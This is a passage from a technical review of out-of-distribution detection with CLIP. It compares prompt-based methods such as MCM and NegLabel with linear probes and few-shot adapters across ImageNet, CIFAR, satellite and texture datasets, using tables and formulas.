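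Adding ordinary noise to the images made little difference to detection. Rewording the prompts without changing their purpose did affect detection, and corrupting the text made it worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that image embeddings capture high-level content, which survives pixel noise, and that the text encoder or its alignment with images is more fragile.

They formalise the finding about wording as follows. Let $P_1$ be a set of prompts, $P_2$ a random rewording of it and $H$ the detection performance. Then

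$$\Pr\big(|H(P_1)-H(P_2)|>\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The statement means that rewording the prompt nearly always changes performance by more than $\varepsilon$. The change is described only as "practically meaningful", with no values for $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$, so the statement doesn't specify the size of the effect.

The result may not carry over fully to MCM, which has no OOD prompts. When a method does use OOD prompts, a few generic phrases have to represent everything outside the ID classes, and their exact wording matters a lot at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, raising an image's similarity to "an unrelated object" by 0.02 multiplies that prompt's softmax weight, before normalization, by 7.4. On ImageNet, MCM's dependence on wording is spread over 1,000 class prompts.

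Lee and colleagues also conclude that detection with vision-language models beats detection from images alone. This isn't evidence about linear probes, because their image-only detectors were ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, without CLIP features.

### Knowing the names of the OOD classes

Better wording can only describe the ID classes more accurately. Another way to improve the text classifier is to give it names for what an image might show instead. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan introduced this in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). In the notation of Ming and colleagues, there are $K$ ID names and $L$ candidate OOD names, $s_j$ is the image's similarity to prompt $j$, and the score is

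$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L}e^{s_j/\tau}} .$$

The score is the total probability that the softmax gives to the ID classes. Without the negative labels, it would be 1 for every image, so all its information comes from how the softmax divides probability between the ID class names and the negative labels.

Fort and colleagues took the candidate labels from the OOD test set, which worked well on the CIFAR datasets. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that knowing every OOD class can be considered an unfair advantage. If CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 the OOD dataset, a detector given all the names only has to choose among 110 classes, which is ordinary zero-shot classification. A deployed detector has to reject things that nobody thought to list. When Rozumnyi and colleagues added the correct names of the OOD objects, they found that the advantage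 can be very large. Neither MCM nor a probe gets this help, so comparing them with a detector that does is a poor test of text prompts themselves.

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed ZOC to work without a preset list of OOD names. They trained a text decoder to suggest candidate names from each image's CLIP embedding. However, the decoder may correctly name the class of an ID image, and that name would then count as evidence that the image is OOD. Ming and colleagues built a stronger version with a better caption generator and a filter that removes names overlapping with the ID classes. MCM still beat it on every OOD set they tested with ImageNet-20 as ID.

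Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that whether ZOC helps depends on the ID dataset. With ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with coarser image patches, ZOC raised far-OOD AUROC over MCM from 80.0% to 86.9% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 90.2% to 81.6% on ImageNet. Ming and colleagues had predicted that ZOC would have problems at ImageNet's scale, because its decoder was trained on a captioned image collection that doesn't cover many ImageNet categories.

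Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built CLIPN by training a second text encoder for prompts containing "no", so that CLIP could also judge whether an image lacks the named object. They trained it on general image-caption pairs and used no ID images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left CLIPN out of their comparison because they couldn't reproduce its published results.

### How NegLabel chooses its words

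Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, replaced the known OOD names with thousands of words from a dictionary. Their method, NegLabel, chooses the words from the ID names alone and involves no training:

1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and embed each one in a prompt with CLIP's text encoder.
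2. For each word $w$, compute the distance $-\cos(t_w,t_k)$ to every ID class $k$, and take the 5th percentile of these distances.
3. Keep the 10,000 words for which this value is largest. These are the negative labels.
4. Divide them into equal groups, compute the score $S(x)$ above for each group with its words as the candidates, and average the results.

The percentile in step 2 keeps one unusual ID class from excluding a word. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is roughly the word's distance from its 50th closest class. A word can therefore be very close to a few ImageNet classes and still be selected.

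To see what negative labels add, suppose the ID classes are "dog" and "vase", the only negative label is "fern", and the temperature is 0.01.

| Image | "dog" | "vase" | "fern" | MCM, $\tau=1$ | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.520 | 0.999 |
| A fern | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.520 | 0.018 |

"Vase" stands out from "dog" by the same amount in both images, so MCM gives the images the same score at any temperature. NegLabel gives the second image a lower score because "fern" fits it much better than either class does. NegLabel also sums over all ID classes in the numerator, so its score doesn't drop when an image of a husky matches "husky" and "malamute" equally well, whereas MSP at a low temperature would fall to about a half.

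Step 4 reduces the effect of accidental matches. If the vase image had a similarity of 0.29 to one of the 10,000 words, a single softmax over all of them would give the image a score of at most 0.12. With 100 groups, that match lowers only one group's score. But averaging would also dilute a single correct match on an OOD image, so the method works best if OOD images match words in many groups.

Jiang and colleagues justify the large number of words with a simplified detector that only counts matches. In this model, each word matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$. If matches are independent, the counts over $M$ words follow binomial distributions whose means differ by $M(p_2-p_1)$, while their spread grows only with $\sqrt M$. If $p_1$ is 1.0% and $p_2$ is 1.2%, the average counts with 1,000 words are 10 and 12, and the AUROC is about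 67%. With 10,000 words, they are 100 and 120, and the AUROC is about 91%.

Real matches aren't independent. An image that matches "fern" will probably match "bracken" too, so the gain should level off sooner than this. (Jiang and colleagues also give a version in which each word has its own probability, but it still treats the words as independent.) The more serious assumption is that $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$. Jiang and colleagues would ideally choose words far from the ID *images*, but a zero-shot method has no ID images, so they use distance from the ID names instead.

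### Where negative labels help and where they fail

On ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues report that NegLabel reaches an average AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40% on the four usual test sets, better than the energy-scored probe of Ming and colleagues with either size of CLIP. NegLabel also avoids the unfair advantage Fort and colleagues got from using the names of the OOD test classes. Still, the four test sets consist largely of plants, scenes and patterns, and a big dictionary has plenty of words for these.

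Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested NegLabel on a wider range of ID datasets. For satellite images, they used PatternNet, with 19 classes as ID and the other 19 as near OOD. They split the 47 categories of Textures the same way, with 23 as ID. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent for ViT-B/16.

| ID dataset | Near OOD, MCM | Near OOD, NegLabel | Far OOD, MCM | Far OOD, NegLabel |
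|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.90 | 73.15 | 91.33 | 94.65 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.60 | 86.08 | 96.90 | 97.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.63 | 70.10 | 79.10 | 66.77 |
| Satellite images | 71.85 | 65.85 | 86.81 | 98.49 |
| Textures | 61.84 | 55.03 | 86.91 | 90.67 |

NegLabel beats MCM on both versions of ImageNet. With satellite images, it becomes nearly perfect at rejecting far-OOD images such as handwritten digits, but worse at rejecting other kinds of satellite image. On near-OOD textures, it is not much better than chance, while a trained probe does far better. The larger ViT-L/14 also loses near-OOD performance on satellite images, textures and CIFAR-100.

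NegLabel's selection step may explain the near-OOD failures. Among the satellite classes, "parking lot" is ID and "parking space" is OOD. Among the textures, "polka-dotted" is ID and "dotted" is OOD. The words that would identify these OOD images resemble the ID names, so the selection tends to discard them. The remaining words name quite different things, so they help detect images of digits but not of parking spaces.

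The number of classes probably matters too. The 5th percentile corresponds to about the 50th closest class on ImageNet but only about the second closest with 19 or 23 classes, so a word similar to just two of them is already less likely to be selected. In the table, NegLabel improves near-OOD detection by 4 points with 1,000 classes but worsens it by 6 and 7 points with 19 and 23. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and with ViT-B/32 NegLabel improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 by 4 points. Running NegLabel on the satellite images with a higher percentile would be a simple test.

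CLIP also matches class names to images less reliably outside ImageNet's usual subjects. Its zero-shot accuracy was only 70% on the 19 satellite classes and 56% on the 23 textures. If a class name fits its own images poorly, an unrelated dictionary word may fit them better, and ID images may then match at least as many negative labels as OOD images do.

### Negative labels against a probe on the same encoder

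Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also provide results for a probe and several prompt-only methods on the same CLIP encoders. The table gives AUROC with ImageNet as the ID dataset, averaged over near and far OOD. GL-MCM, by Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2025), extends MCM by also matching local parts of the image to the class names. The probe's score is entropy, which is low when the classifier puts most of its probability on a few classes.

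| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 80.12 | 82.36 |
| GL-MCM | 81.52 | 82.39 |
| TAG with MSP | 78.77 | 83.21 |
| NegLabel | 83.90 | 86.33 |
| Probe, entropy | 80.72 | 87.23 |

The probe beats MCM by 0.6 points with the smaller encoder and by 4.9 with the larger one. It trails NegLabel by 3.2 points with the smaller encoder but leads by 0.9 with the larger one. On ImageNet, 10,000 well-chosen words can therefore help detection about as much as a million labelled images. The words don't improve classification, because NegLabel still picks the ID class with the most similar prompt. With ViT-B/16, NegLabel's classification accuracy is 67%, compared with 75% for this probe.

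The comparison probably understates what a probe can do. Entropy, like MSP, is computed from the softmax, and in Ming and colleagues' experiments a probe on ImageNet did much better with energy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues don't report an energy score for their probe.

Of the text-based methods discussed here, Hu and colleagues' method has the highest reported AUROC on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, at 97.75%. But it also learns from unlabelled test images, so unlike MCM and NegLabel, it isn't a prompt-only method. A fair comparison would be with a probe that can also adapt to the test images.

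## When only a few labelled images are available

Most of the probes discussed so far were trained on all of ImageNet, which has about 1,280 labelled images per class. Many applications have ten or fewer per class. A probe trained on so few images can be less accurate than the text classifier and worse at OOD detection.

### What a probe has to learn from scratch

With the 512-dimensional embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/16, a linear probe for ImageNet has 512,000 weights. The text classifier has the same number, but the text encoder supplies them. *A Survey of Low-shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation via Representer Theorem* (2024) describes the probe's weights as learned from scratch. The probe is given "cat" only as a class number, so everything it learns about cats has to come from the labelled images.

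A made-up example shows how quickly this matters. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding separates cats (at 1) from dogs (at −1), while 500 other coordinates vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. A simple probe takes the average cat embedding minus the average dog embedding as its direction and predicts "cat" if an image's dot product with it is positive. With $n$ images per class, each irrelevant coordinate of that direction contains an accidental difference with variance $2(0.3)^2/n$. The dot product for a new cat then has a mean of 2 and a variance of

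$$500\times 0.3^2\times\frac{2(0.3)^2}{n}=\frac{8.1}{n}.$$

Suppose also that the prompts give a direction 60 degrees away from the ideal one.

| Images per class | Probe's error rate | Text classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 8% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The linear probe matches the zero-shot prompt at about eight labelled images, where both directions are roughly 60 degrees off. More images keep improving the probe but don't change the text direction.

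Small training sets can hurt detection in two further ways. If the few training images of cats all show them on sofas, an empty sofa may get a high score for "cat". Also, a regularised probe's rows are weighted sums of training embeddings, so its scores don't change along directions in which those embeddings have no component. With ten classes and one image each, the rows span at most ten of the 512 dimensions, and the probe can't detect an OOD image that is unusual only in the other 502.

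Radford and colleagues (2021) measured how many labelled images per class a linear probe on CLIP's features needs to match the zero-shot classifier's accuracy. The probe needed about four on average across 20 datasets and 16 on ImageNet, with estimates for individual datasets ranging from less than one to 184. Their explanation was that words specify a concept directly, whereas a single photograph contains many things and doesn't show which of them the label refers to. The number of images needed to match zero-shot performance on out-of-distribution detection may differ.

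### Ten images per class with ViT-G

Adaloglou and colleagues also trained few-shot probes on ViT-G, using ten randomly chosen images per class (labelled "p = 10" in their results table) and averaging AUROC over five runs. On ImageNet, ten images per class is 10,000 images, less than 1% of the training set.

| ID and OOD datasets | Zero-shot softmax | Ten images, MSP | Ten images, energy | All images, energy |
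|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 88.1 | 88.1 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet, NINCO | 83.4 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 90.4 |

With the energy score, the ten-image probe does worse than the prompts on three of the four pairs, but only the gap on CIFAR-100 is large. The 0.4-point gap on NINCO could easily be due to which images were drawn (the paper gives no spread for these runs), and with MSP the probe does better there. The probe's only clear win is on ImageNet-O with the energy score. With MSP, it ties exactly with the prompts on that pair.

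Pseudo-label probing, which trains on all the images using labels from the text encoder, beat the probe trained on ten labelled images per class on all four pairs when both used the energy score. The margin was 5.7 points on NINCO and 0.6 on ImageNet-O. So with the class names and a large stock of unlabelled ID images, pseudo-labelling all of them seems better than labelling ten per class by hand and discarding the rest.

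### How quickly detection improves

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained probes on five amounts of data, from two images per class to the full training set. They used a vision transformer trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K. It has no text encoder, so their results can't show how many labelled images a probe needs to outperform prompts, but they show how a probe's OOD detection changes as labelled images are added. The table gives results with the energy score. The OOD images are the four usual collections for ImageNet and, for CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

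| Images per class | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.09 | 87.59 | 89.78 | 64.60 |
| 4 | 39.70 | 89.86 | 90.47 | 67.07 |
| 8 | 37.38 | 90.89 | 78.80 | 74.50 |
| 16 | 34.62 | 91.22 | 68.14 | 79.64 |
| All | 34.38 | 91.71 | 53.70 | 84.76 |

On ImageNet, 16 images per class work nearly as well as the full set, but on CIFAR-100, going from 16 to the full set still lowers FPR95 by 14 points. One likely reason is that this encoder had already been trained on labels for ImageNet's classes, so its probe gained little from more images. Another is that Tiny ImageNet resembles CIFAR-100 much more than plants and scenes resemble ImageNet. I wouldn't expect CLIP to level off at 16 images per class on a near-OOD test, since the ViT-G probe gained 7.4 points on NINCO when it was trained on all the images instead of ten per class.

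The best scoring method also depends on the amount of training data. With two images per class on CIFAR-100, scoring by distance to the nearest training images gave an AUROC of 71.32%, compared with 64.60% for the probe. With the full training set, the probe was a point ahead. Until there are enough images to fit a boundary, comparing a new image with the few available ones may work better than training a probe on them.

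An easy OOD test can hide the weaknesses of a probe trained on few images. On Food-101, the two-image probe classified only 47.89% of the dishes correctly, yet it wrongly accepted just 1.33% of the OOD images.

### Learning the prompt

Several methods use the labelled images to adjust the text classifier instead of replacing it. In CoOp, training replaces the words "a photo of a" with $M$ learned vectors $v_1,\dots,v_M$. The row for class $k$ is the text encoder's output for the sequence

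$$[v_1,\dots,v_M,\text{name}_k],$$

and training adjusts the vectors to minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled images, with both encoders frozen. With four vectors of 512 numbers each, shared by all classes, that makes 2,048 trainable numbers, compared with 512,000 for the ImageNet probe. The class names still supply most of the information.

The text encoder therefore remains usable, and a new class can be added just by putting its name after the learned vectors, although vectors tuned to the old classes may suit it less well. CoCoOp, a later version intended to generalise better, trains a small network that shifts the vectors according to the image, so each image has its own set of class embeddings. New classes can still be added by name.

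LoCoOp changes CoOp's training for the sake of OOD detection. Matching a whole photograph to "dog" can also pull the text embedding towards the lawn behind the dog, and a photograph of a lawn may then score as a dog. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which uses LoCoOp as a baseline, describes the remedy. CLIP compares each local patch of a training image with the class names. If the correct class isn't among the top $k$ matches, the patch counts as background, and training pushes its class probabilities towards being equal:

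$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cross-entropy}}-\lambda\,\bar H_{\text{background}},$$

where $\bar H_{\text{background}}$ is the average entropy of those probabilities. The background of ID photographs thus stands in for OOD images, which the method never sees. LoCoOp trains the same prompt vectors as CoOp, so new class names work in the same way.

### Adding images to the text classifier

Tip-Adapter keeps the text embeddings and stores the embeddings of the labelled images next to them. If $s_k$ is an image's similarity to the prompt for class $k$, and $s_{k,i}$ its similarity to the $i$-th of $n$ stored images of that class, the combined similarity is

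$$s_k+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\beta(1-s_{k,i})}.$$

The exponential makes close matches count for much more than distant ones. With $\beta=5$, a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.61, while a similarity of 0.5 contributes only 0.08. Tip-Adapter trains nothing, and a class can be added with its name and a few images. A name alone also works, but the new class then lacks the increase in score that the other classes get from their images. Tip-Adapter-F also trains the stored embeddings, so the embeddings of a class added later would be untrained.

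A third possibility is a probe that starts from the text embeddings. The earlier formula for a probe's rows came from a penalty on the size of the weights. If the penalty is instead on their distance from the text classifier's rows $t_k/\tau$, the same calculation gives

$$w_k=\frac{t_k}{\tau}+\frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf 1[y_i=k]-p_k(z_i)\big)z_i .$$

A strong penalty leaves the zero-shot classifier almost unchanged, and a weak one lets training on the images change it. In directions that the training images don't cover, each row keeps its text value instead of dropping to zero, which might help with the OOD images that a small probe can't detect. The text encoder can still supply a row for a new class, but its logits may be systematically too high or too low because all the old rows were trained together without it.

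LP++ similarly adds a learned multiple of each class's text embedding to that class's row of the probe. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) reports that, on one dataset, a standard probe's accuracy rose from 68.88% with the fewest labelled images to 91.14% with the most, while LP++'s rose from 88.56% to 92.73%. The text therefore mattered most when images were scarce. These results cover only accuracy, and the detection studies discussed here don't test a text-initialised probe.

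### Ming and Li's comparison

Ming and Li tested CoOp, CoCoOp, Tip-Adapter and Tip-Adapter-F on CLIP ViT-B/16 with 16 labelled images per class. Their in-distribution datasets were Caltech-101, Stanford-Cars, Food-101, Oxford-Pets and ImageNet, and their OOD images came from the four usual collections. The table shows accuracy and average FPR95 on Caltech-101, in percent. The last three columns differ only in which OOD score they use.

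| Method | ID accuracy | Maximum similarity | MCM | Softmax at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 92.90 | 37.96 | 15.28 | 17.88 |
| Tip-Adapter | 95.01 | 13.86 | 6.19 | 16.15 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 95.66 | 14.78 | 6.07 | 20.05 |
| CoOp | 95.30 | 8.35 | 6.41 | 26.66 |
| CoCoOp | 95.00 | 5.94 | 5.02 | 19.13 |

With MCM, all four methods cut the zero-shot FPR95 by more than half. The plain probe, scored with MSP, had an FPR95 of 14.04%, about the same as zero-shot MCM. The labelled images therefore helped much more when added to the text classifier than when used in place of it. The probe clearly beat zero-shot MCM only on Textures, where its FPR95 was 7.15% against 14.98%.

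Ming and Li attribute the probe's weaker results to overfitting, but the number of trainable weights can't be the whole explanation. Tip-Adapter-F stores and trains 16 embeddings per class, so it has about 16 times as many trainable weights as a probe on the same features. But it starts from useful values and keeps the text term.

The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than either, with an FPR95 of 46.34%. It needs a covariance matrix, and Ming and Li point out that a few images aren't enough to estimate one accurately in so many dimensions.

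Whether prompt learning improves OOD detection can also depend on the choice of score. At CLIP's default temperature of 0.01, CoOp's FPR95 is almost 9 points higher than the zero-shot classifier's. CoOp is also trained at a low temperature, which presumably teaches the classifier to separate its top class from similarly scored classes even when the image is OOD. MCM depends less on those other classes at a higher temperature.

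Ming and Li found that prompt learning reduced the angle between ID images and their closest class embedding and increased it for OOD images, each by only a few degrees. Since the image encoder is frozen, these changes come from the class embeddings. Detection with CoOp and CoCoOp also improved with more images per class, provided the score was maximum similarity or MCM.

Few-shot tuning had little room to improve detection on the three fine-grained datasets, because zero-shot detection was already close to perfect. On Stanford-Cars, Tip-Adapter-F raised accuracy from 65.27% to 83.40%, while FPR95 with MCM went from 0.11% to 0.06%. There was more room for improvement on ImageNet, where CoOp with MCM had an average FPR95 of 37.74%. This was 5 points lower than the zero-shot result with the same encoder and about the same as zero-shot CLIP-L.

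### Sixteen images against the whole of ImageNet

A more recent method, from Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026), in *GP-Adapter*, uses the labelled images to estimate uncertainty. For each class it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with a variance. The variance is small near the class's labelled images and grows with distance from them. A second Gaussian process does the same with the class's prompts. The combined prediction gives the images a weight of 0.15 and the text 0.85, and a softmax turns the predictions into class probabilities $p_k$. The OOD score is

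$$\max_k p_k\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2_{\max}-\sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\max}+\sigma^2_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\max}$ and $\sigma^2_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances over the classes. An ID image should be close to the examples of one class and far from the rest, which makes the fraction large. An OOD image is far from all of them, so its variances are more alike.

Saito and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 and the usual four OOD datasets. The last row adds the energy-scored probe of Ming and colleagues, which used an encoder of the same size and the full training set. The two studies' results for zero-shot MCM differ by less than 0.1 points, so the comparison is probably fair.

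| Method | Labelled images per class | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 42.82 | 90.76 |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 35.47 | 90.83 |
| CoOp | 16 | 37.21 | 91.62 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 33.38 | 92.85 |
| GP-Adapter | 16 | 36.04 | 92.12 |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp's prompts | 16 | 30.23 | 93.58 |
| Probe, energy | about 1,280 | 35.92 | 92.26 |

LoCoOp and the combined method both beat the full-data probe with about 1% of its labelled images, which is good evidence for using the text encoder, at least on far-OOD images. The results are weaker evidence for labelling images at all, because GL-MCM uses no labelled images and has a lower FPR95 than CoOp. NegLabel also uses no ID images, and Jiang and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 25.40% for it, lower than every figure in the table.

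LoCoOp's advantage depends on the encoder as well. When Saito and colleagues used CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, LoCoOp's FPR95 was 49.79%, compared with 49.66% for zero-shot MCM. CoOp still improved on MCM by 5 points with this encoder.

As in the comparison of probe and text boundaries, labelled images helped much more with plants and textures than with scenes. GP-Adapter by itself cut MCM's FPR95 from 30.94% to 15.78% on iNaturalist and by 9 points on Textures, but barely changed it on SUN (37.54% against 37.67%).

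GP-Adapter performed about as well as MCM with one, two or four images per class, and better with eight. More images don't help every method. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that a few-shot detector called ID-like had a higher FPR95 with four images per class than with one, though the "OOD" images in that test were unusual pictures of ImageNet classes, such as sketches.

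Saito and colleagues don't include a plain probe on CLIP features, and other recent few-shot studies also seem to omit it. It is therefore unknown how many labelled images a probe needs to outperform MCM on ImageNet. Training a probe at each of their five training-set sizes, and scoring it with both MSP and energy, would show this.

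## Satellite images, textures, noisy labels and changed image styles

Most of the comparisons so far used everyday photographs with clean labels, which suit CLIP well. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared a probe with text prompts on satellite images, textures, and known classes in unfamiliar styles, and after training the probe on wrong labels. The probe was far better at near-OOD detection on satellite images and textures, but the prompts were better when the image style changed.

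### Six settings with one encoder

Both classifiers used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and MSP scoring. The text classifier kept CLIP's own temperature and the prompt "a photo of a ..." throughout. The probe was trained on all the labelled ID images.

The satellite and texture settings use the same ID and near-OOD classes as the NegLabel tests. Two more settings use CIFAR-100, one with correct training labels and one with labels from crowd workers, who got about 40% of them wrong. The test labels are correct in both. The last two settings use ImageNet, one with its ordinary test images and one with a larger test set that adds artistic renderings, corrupted photographs and harder photographs of the same classes. The added images are examples of covariate shift, so they count as ID.

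The near-OOD set is CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100 and NINCO for ImageNet. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits for the satellite and texture datasets, photos of house numbers for CIFAR-100, and iNaturalist plants for ImageNet. The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent.

| ID setting | Accuracy, probe | Accuracy, text | Near OOD, probe | Near OOD, text | Far OOD, probe | Far OOD, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
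| Satellite images | 99.59 | 70.12 | 96.32 | 72.50 | 99.94 | 90.56 |
| Textures | 83.70 | 55.76 | 80.74 | 59.63 | 96.40 | 85.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.98 | 66.50 | 79.90 | 73.99 | 93.30 | 82.19 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | 71.21 | 66.50 | 74.55 | 73.99 | 92.79 | 82.19 |
| ImageNet | 74.61 | 67.01 | 76.92 | 75.06 | 89.07 | 88.54 |
| ImageNet, changed styles | 61.94 | 59.22 | 60.40 | 66.17 | 74.91 | 81.90 |

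Temperature can't explain the two largest near-OOD gaps, on satellite images and textures, because MCM's AUROC at temperature 1 is within about 2 points of the text classifier's in both settings.

### Accuracy gain as a guide to detection gain

Subtracting the text classifier's results from the probe's gives the gain from probing, in percentage points:

| ID setting | Accuracy gain | Near-OOD gain | Far-OOD gain |
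|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | +29.5 | +23.8 | +9.4 |
| Textures | +27.9 | +21.1 | +10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | +13.5 | +5.9 | +11.1 |
| ImageNet | +7.6 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | +4.7 | +0.6 | +10.6 |
| ImageNet, changed styles | +2.7 | −5.8 | −7.0 |

The near-OOD gains rank in the same order as the accuracy gains. A line fitted to the six points has a slope of about 1, so the near-OOD gain is roughly the accuracy gain minus 6.5, and every point is within 2.4 of the line. The far-OOD gains don't follow this order. With noisy labels, the probe gains only 4.7 points of accuracy but 10.6 points of far-OOD AUROC, more than it gains on the satellite images.

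One plausible reason is that near-OOD detection and classification both depend on telling similar things apart. An encoder that can't tell a parking lot from a freeway will probably also confuse a parking lot with a parking space. It doesn't need to make such fine distinctions to reject a handwritten digit.

Six points on one encoder show a pattern but are not enough to establish a general rule. They come from only four image collections, since the two CIFAR-100 settings share a text classifier and test images, and the two ImageNet settings also overlap. The satellite images and textures largely determine the slope of the line.

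Earlier results also contradict the line when the score changes. With ViT-B, the pseudo-label probe of Adaloglou and colleagues was less accurate than the prompts, but its AUROC on NINCO with the energy score was 3.2 points higher. Ming and colleagues' MSP-scored probe gained 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet, but its far-OOD AUROC was almost 9 points lower than MCM's. A large accuracy gain is therefore a reason to try a probe for near-OOD detection, but the size of the detection gain still has to be measured.

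### Why the prompts do badly on satellite images and textures

The texture names are vague. "Striped", "woven" and "pitted" are ID classes, while "lined", "knitted" and "perforated" are OOD. Many images could reasonably have either label, and the names alone don't show how the annotators chose between them. The probe can learn this from examples, though its near-OOD AUROC of 80.74% suggests that the classes are hard to separate even then.

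Satellite images have clearer classes, but the generic prompt that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used describes them poorly. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) recommends naming the type of image, as in "a satellite photo of tennis court", and notes that well-chosen prompts can significantly improve accuracy. The generic prompt may therefore exaggerate the probe's lead.

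The encoder also matters. *Exploring the Potential of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training for Multi-Source Remote Sensing Data* (2026) compares CLIP with OmniRSCLIP, a version adapted to satellite and aerial images. On four scene datasets, the original ViT-B/16 reaches 61% to 81% zero-shot accuracy, and the adapted model reaches 82% to 95%. The comparison doesn't include OOD detection, but it shows that much of the text classifier's weakness comes from CLIP's training data rather than from the use of text.

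A larger general-purpose encoder also helps on satellite images, where MCM's near-OOD AUROC rose from 71.85% with ViT-B/16 to 81.29% with ViT-L/14. On textures it rose by only 4 points, to 65.87%, which is consistent with the class names being the main problem there.

### Why a probe withstands noisy labels

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, end to end in each setting, starting from ImageNet weights. On CIFAR-100, the noisy labels cut its accuracy by 21.1 points and its near-OOD AUROC by 11.6 points. The probe lost 8.8 points of accuracy and 5.4 points of AUROC. The text classifier's results didn't change because it uses no training labels.

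*Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) points out that label noise can't change a frozen encoder's features, only how well the labels match them. Images of maples stay near each other in feature space even if some are mislabeled. A network trained end to end can change its features to fit the wrong labels.

The effect on a linear layer is easy to calculate if it is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022) uses this set-up, in which the weights have the closed form

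$$\hat W=(F^\top F+\beta I)^{-1}F^\top \hat Y .$$

Each row of $F$ is an image's features, each row of $\hat Y$ has a 1 for the image's given label and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The weights are linear in the labels, so average labels give average weights. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the labels change to a random other class out of $K$. Then

$$\mathbb E[\hat Y]=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)Y+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\mathbf 1,$$

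where $Y$ holds the correct labels and $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones. The second term adds the same amount to every class's score, so it never changes which class wins. With $\eta=0.4$ and $K=100$, the first term shrinks the differences between classes to 60% of their clean size. On average, then, the decision boundaries stay where they were. Any one set of wrong labels still adds random errors to the weights, but these shrink as the number of images grows.

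But people confuse similar classes rather than making mistakes at random. If many maples but few oaks have the wrong label, the boundary between the two moves. This fits the CIFAR-100 results, where label noise lowered the probe's near-OOD AUROC by 5.4 points but its far-OOD AUROC by only half a point.

The ResNet-18 differs from the probe in size and pre-training as well as in how it was trained. *Label Noise* (2024) gives a better-controlled comparison, using a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and CIFAR datasets with human labelling errors. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 90.17% with clean labels to 85.32% with the noisiest. Fine-tuning the whole network after training the probe gave an accuracy of 95.94% with clean labels but 71.88% with the noisiest. On CIFAR-100, noisy labels reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy by twice as much as the probe's, but it remained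 a percentage point more accurate.

*Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (2023) reports that linear probes lose a lot of accuracy when 25% or 50% of the labels are wrong, and that prompt tuning CLIP loses less. This makes sense because the class names provide information that doesn't depend on the training labels.

The probe's OOD results with noisy labels are also weaker over a wider range of test sets. With entropy as the score, its AUROC averaged over near and far OOD was 76.91%, slightly below the ResNet-18's 77.90% and about level with MCM's 76.37%. With ViT-L/14, the probe reached 79.46% and MCM 82.30%. So with 40% of the labels wrong, a probe may offer little or no improvement over text prompts.

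### Why a change of style hurts the probe

Adding the changed images to ImageNet's test set lowered the probe's near-OOD AUROC by 16.5 points and the text classifier's by 8.9. The OOD images stayed the same, so the whole drop comes from the lower scores of the added ID images. AUROC is an average over ID images, so if the changed images made up half the test set, their own AUROC would be about 44% with the probe and 57% with the text classifier. The probe would then score an OOD photograph higher than a changed image of a known class more often than not.

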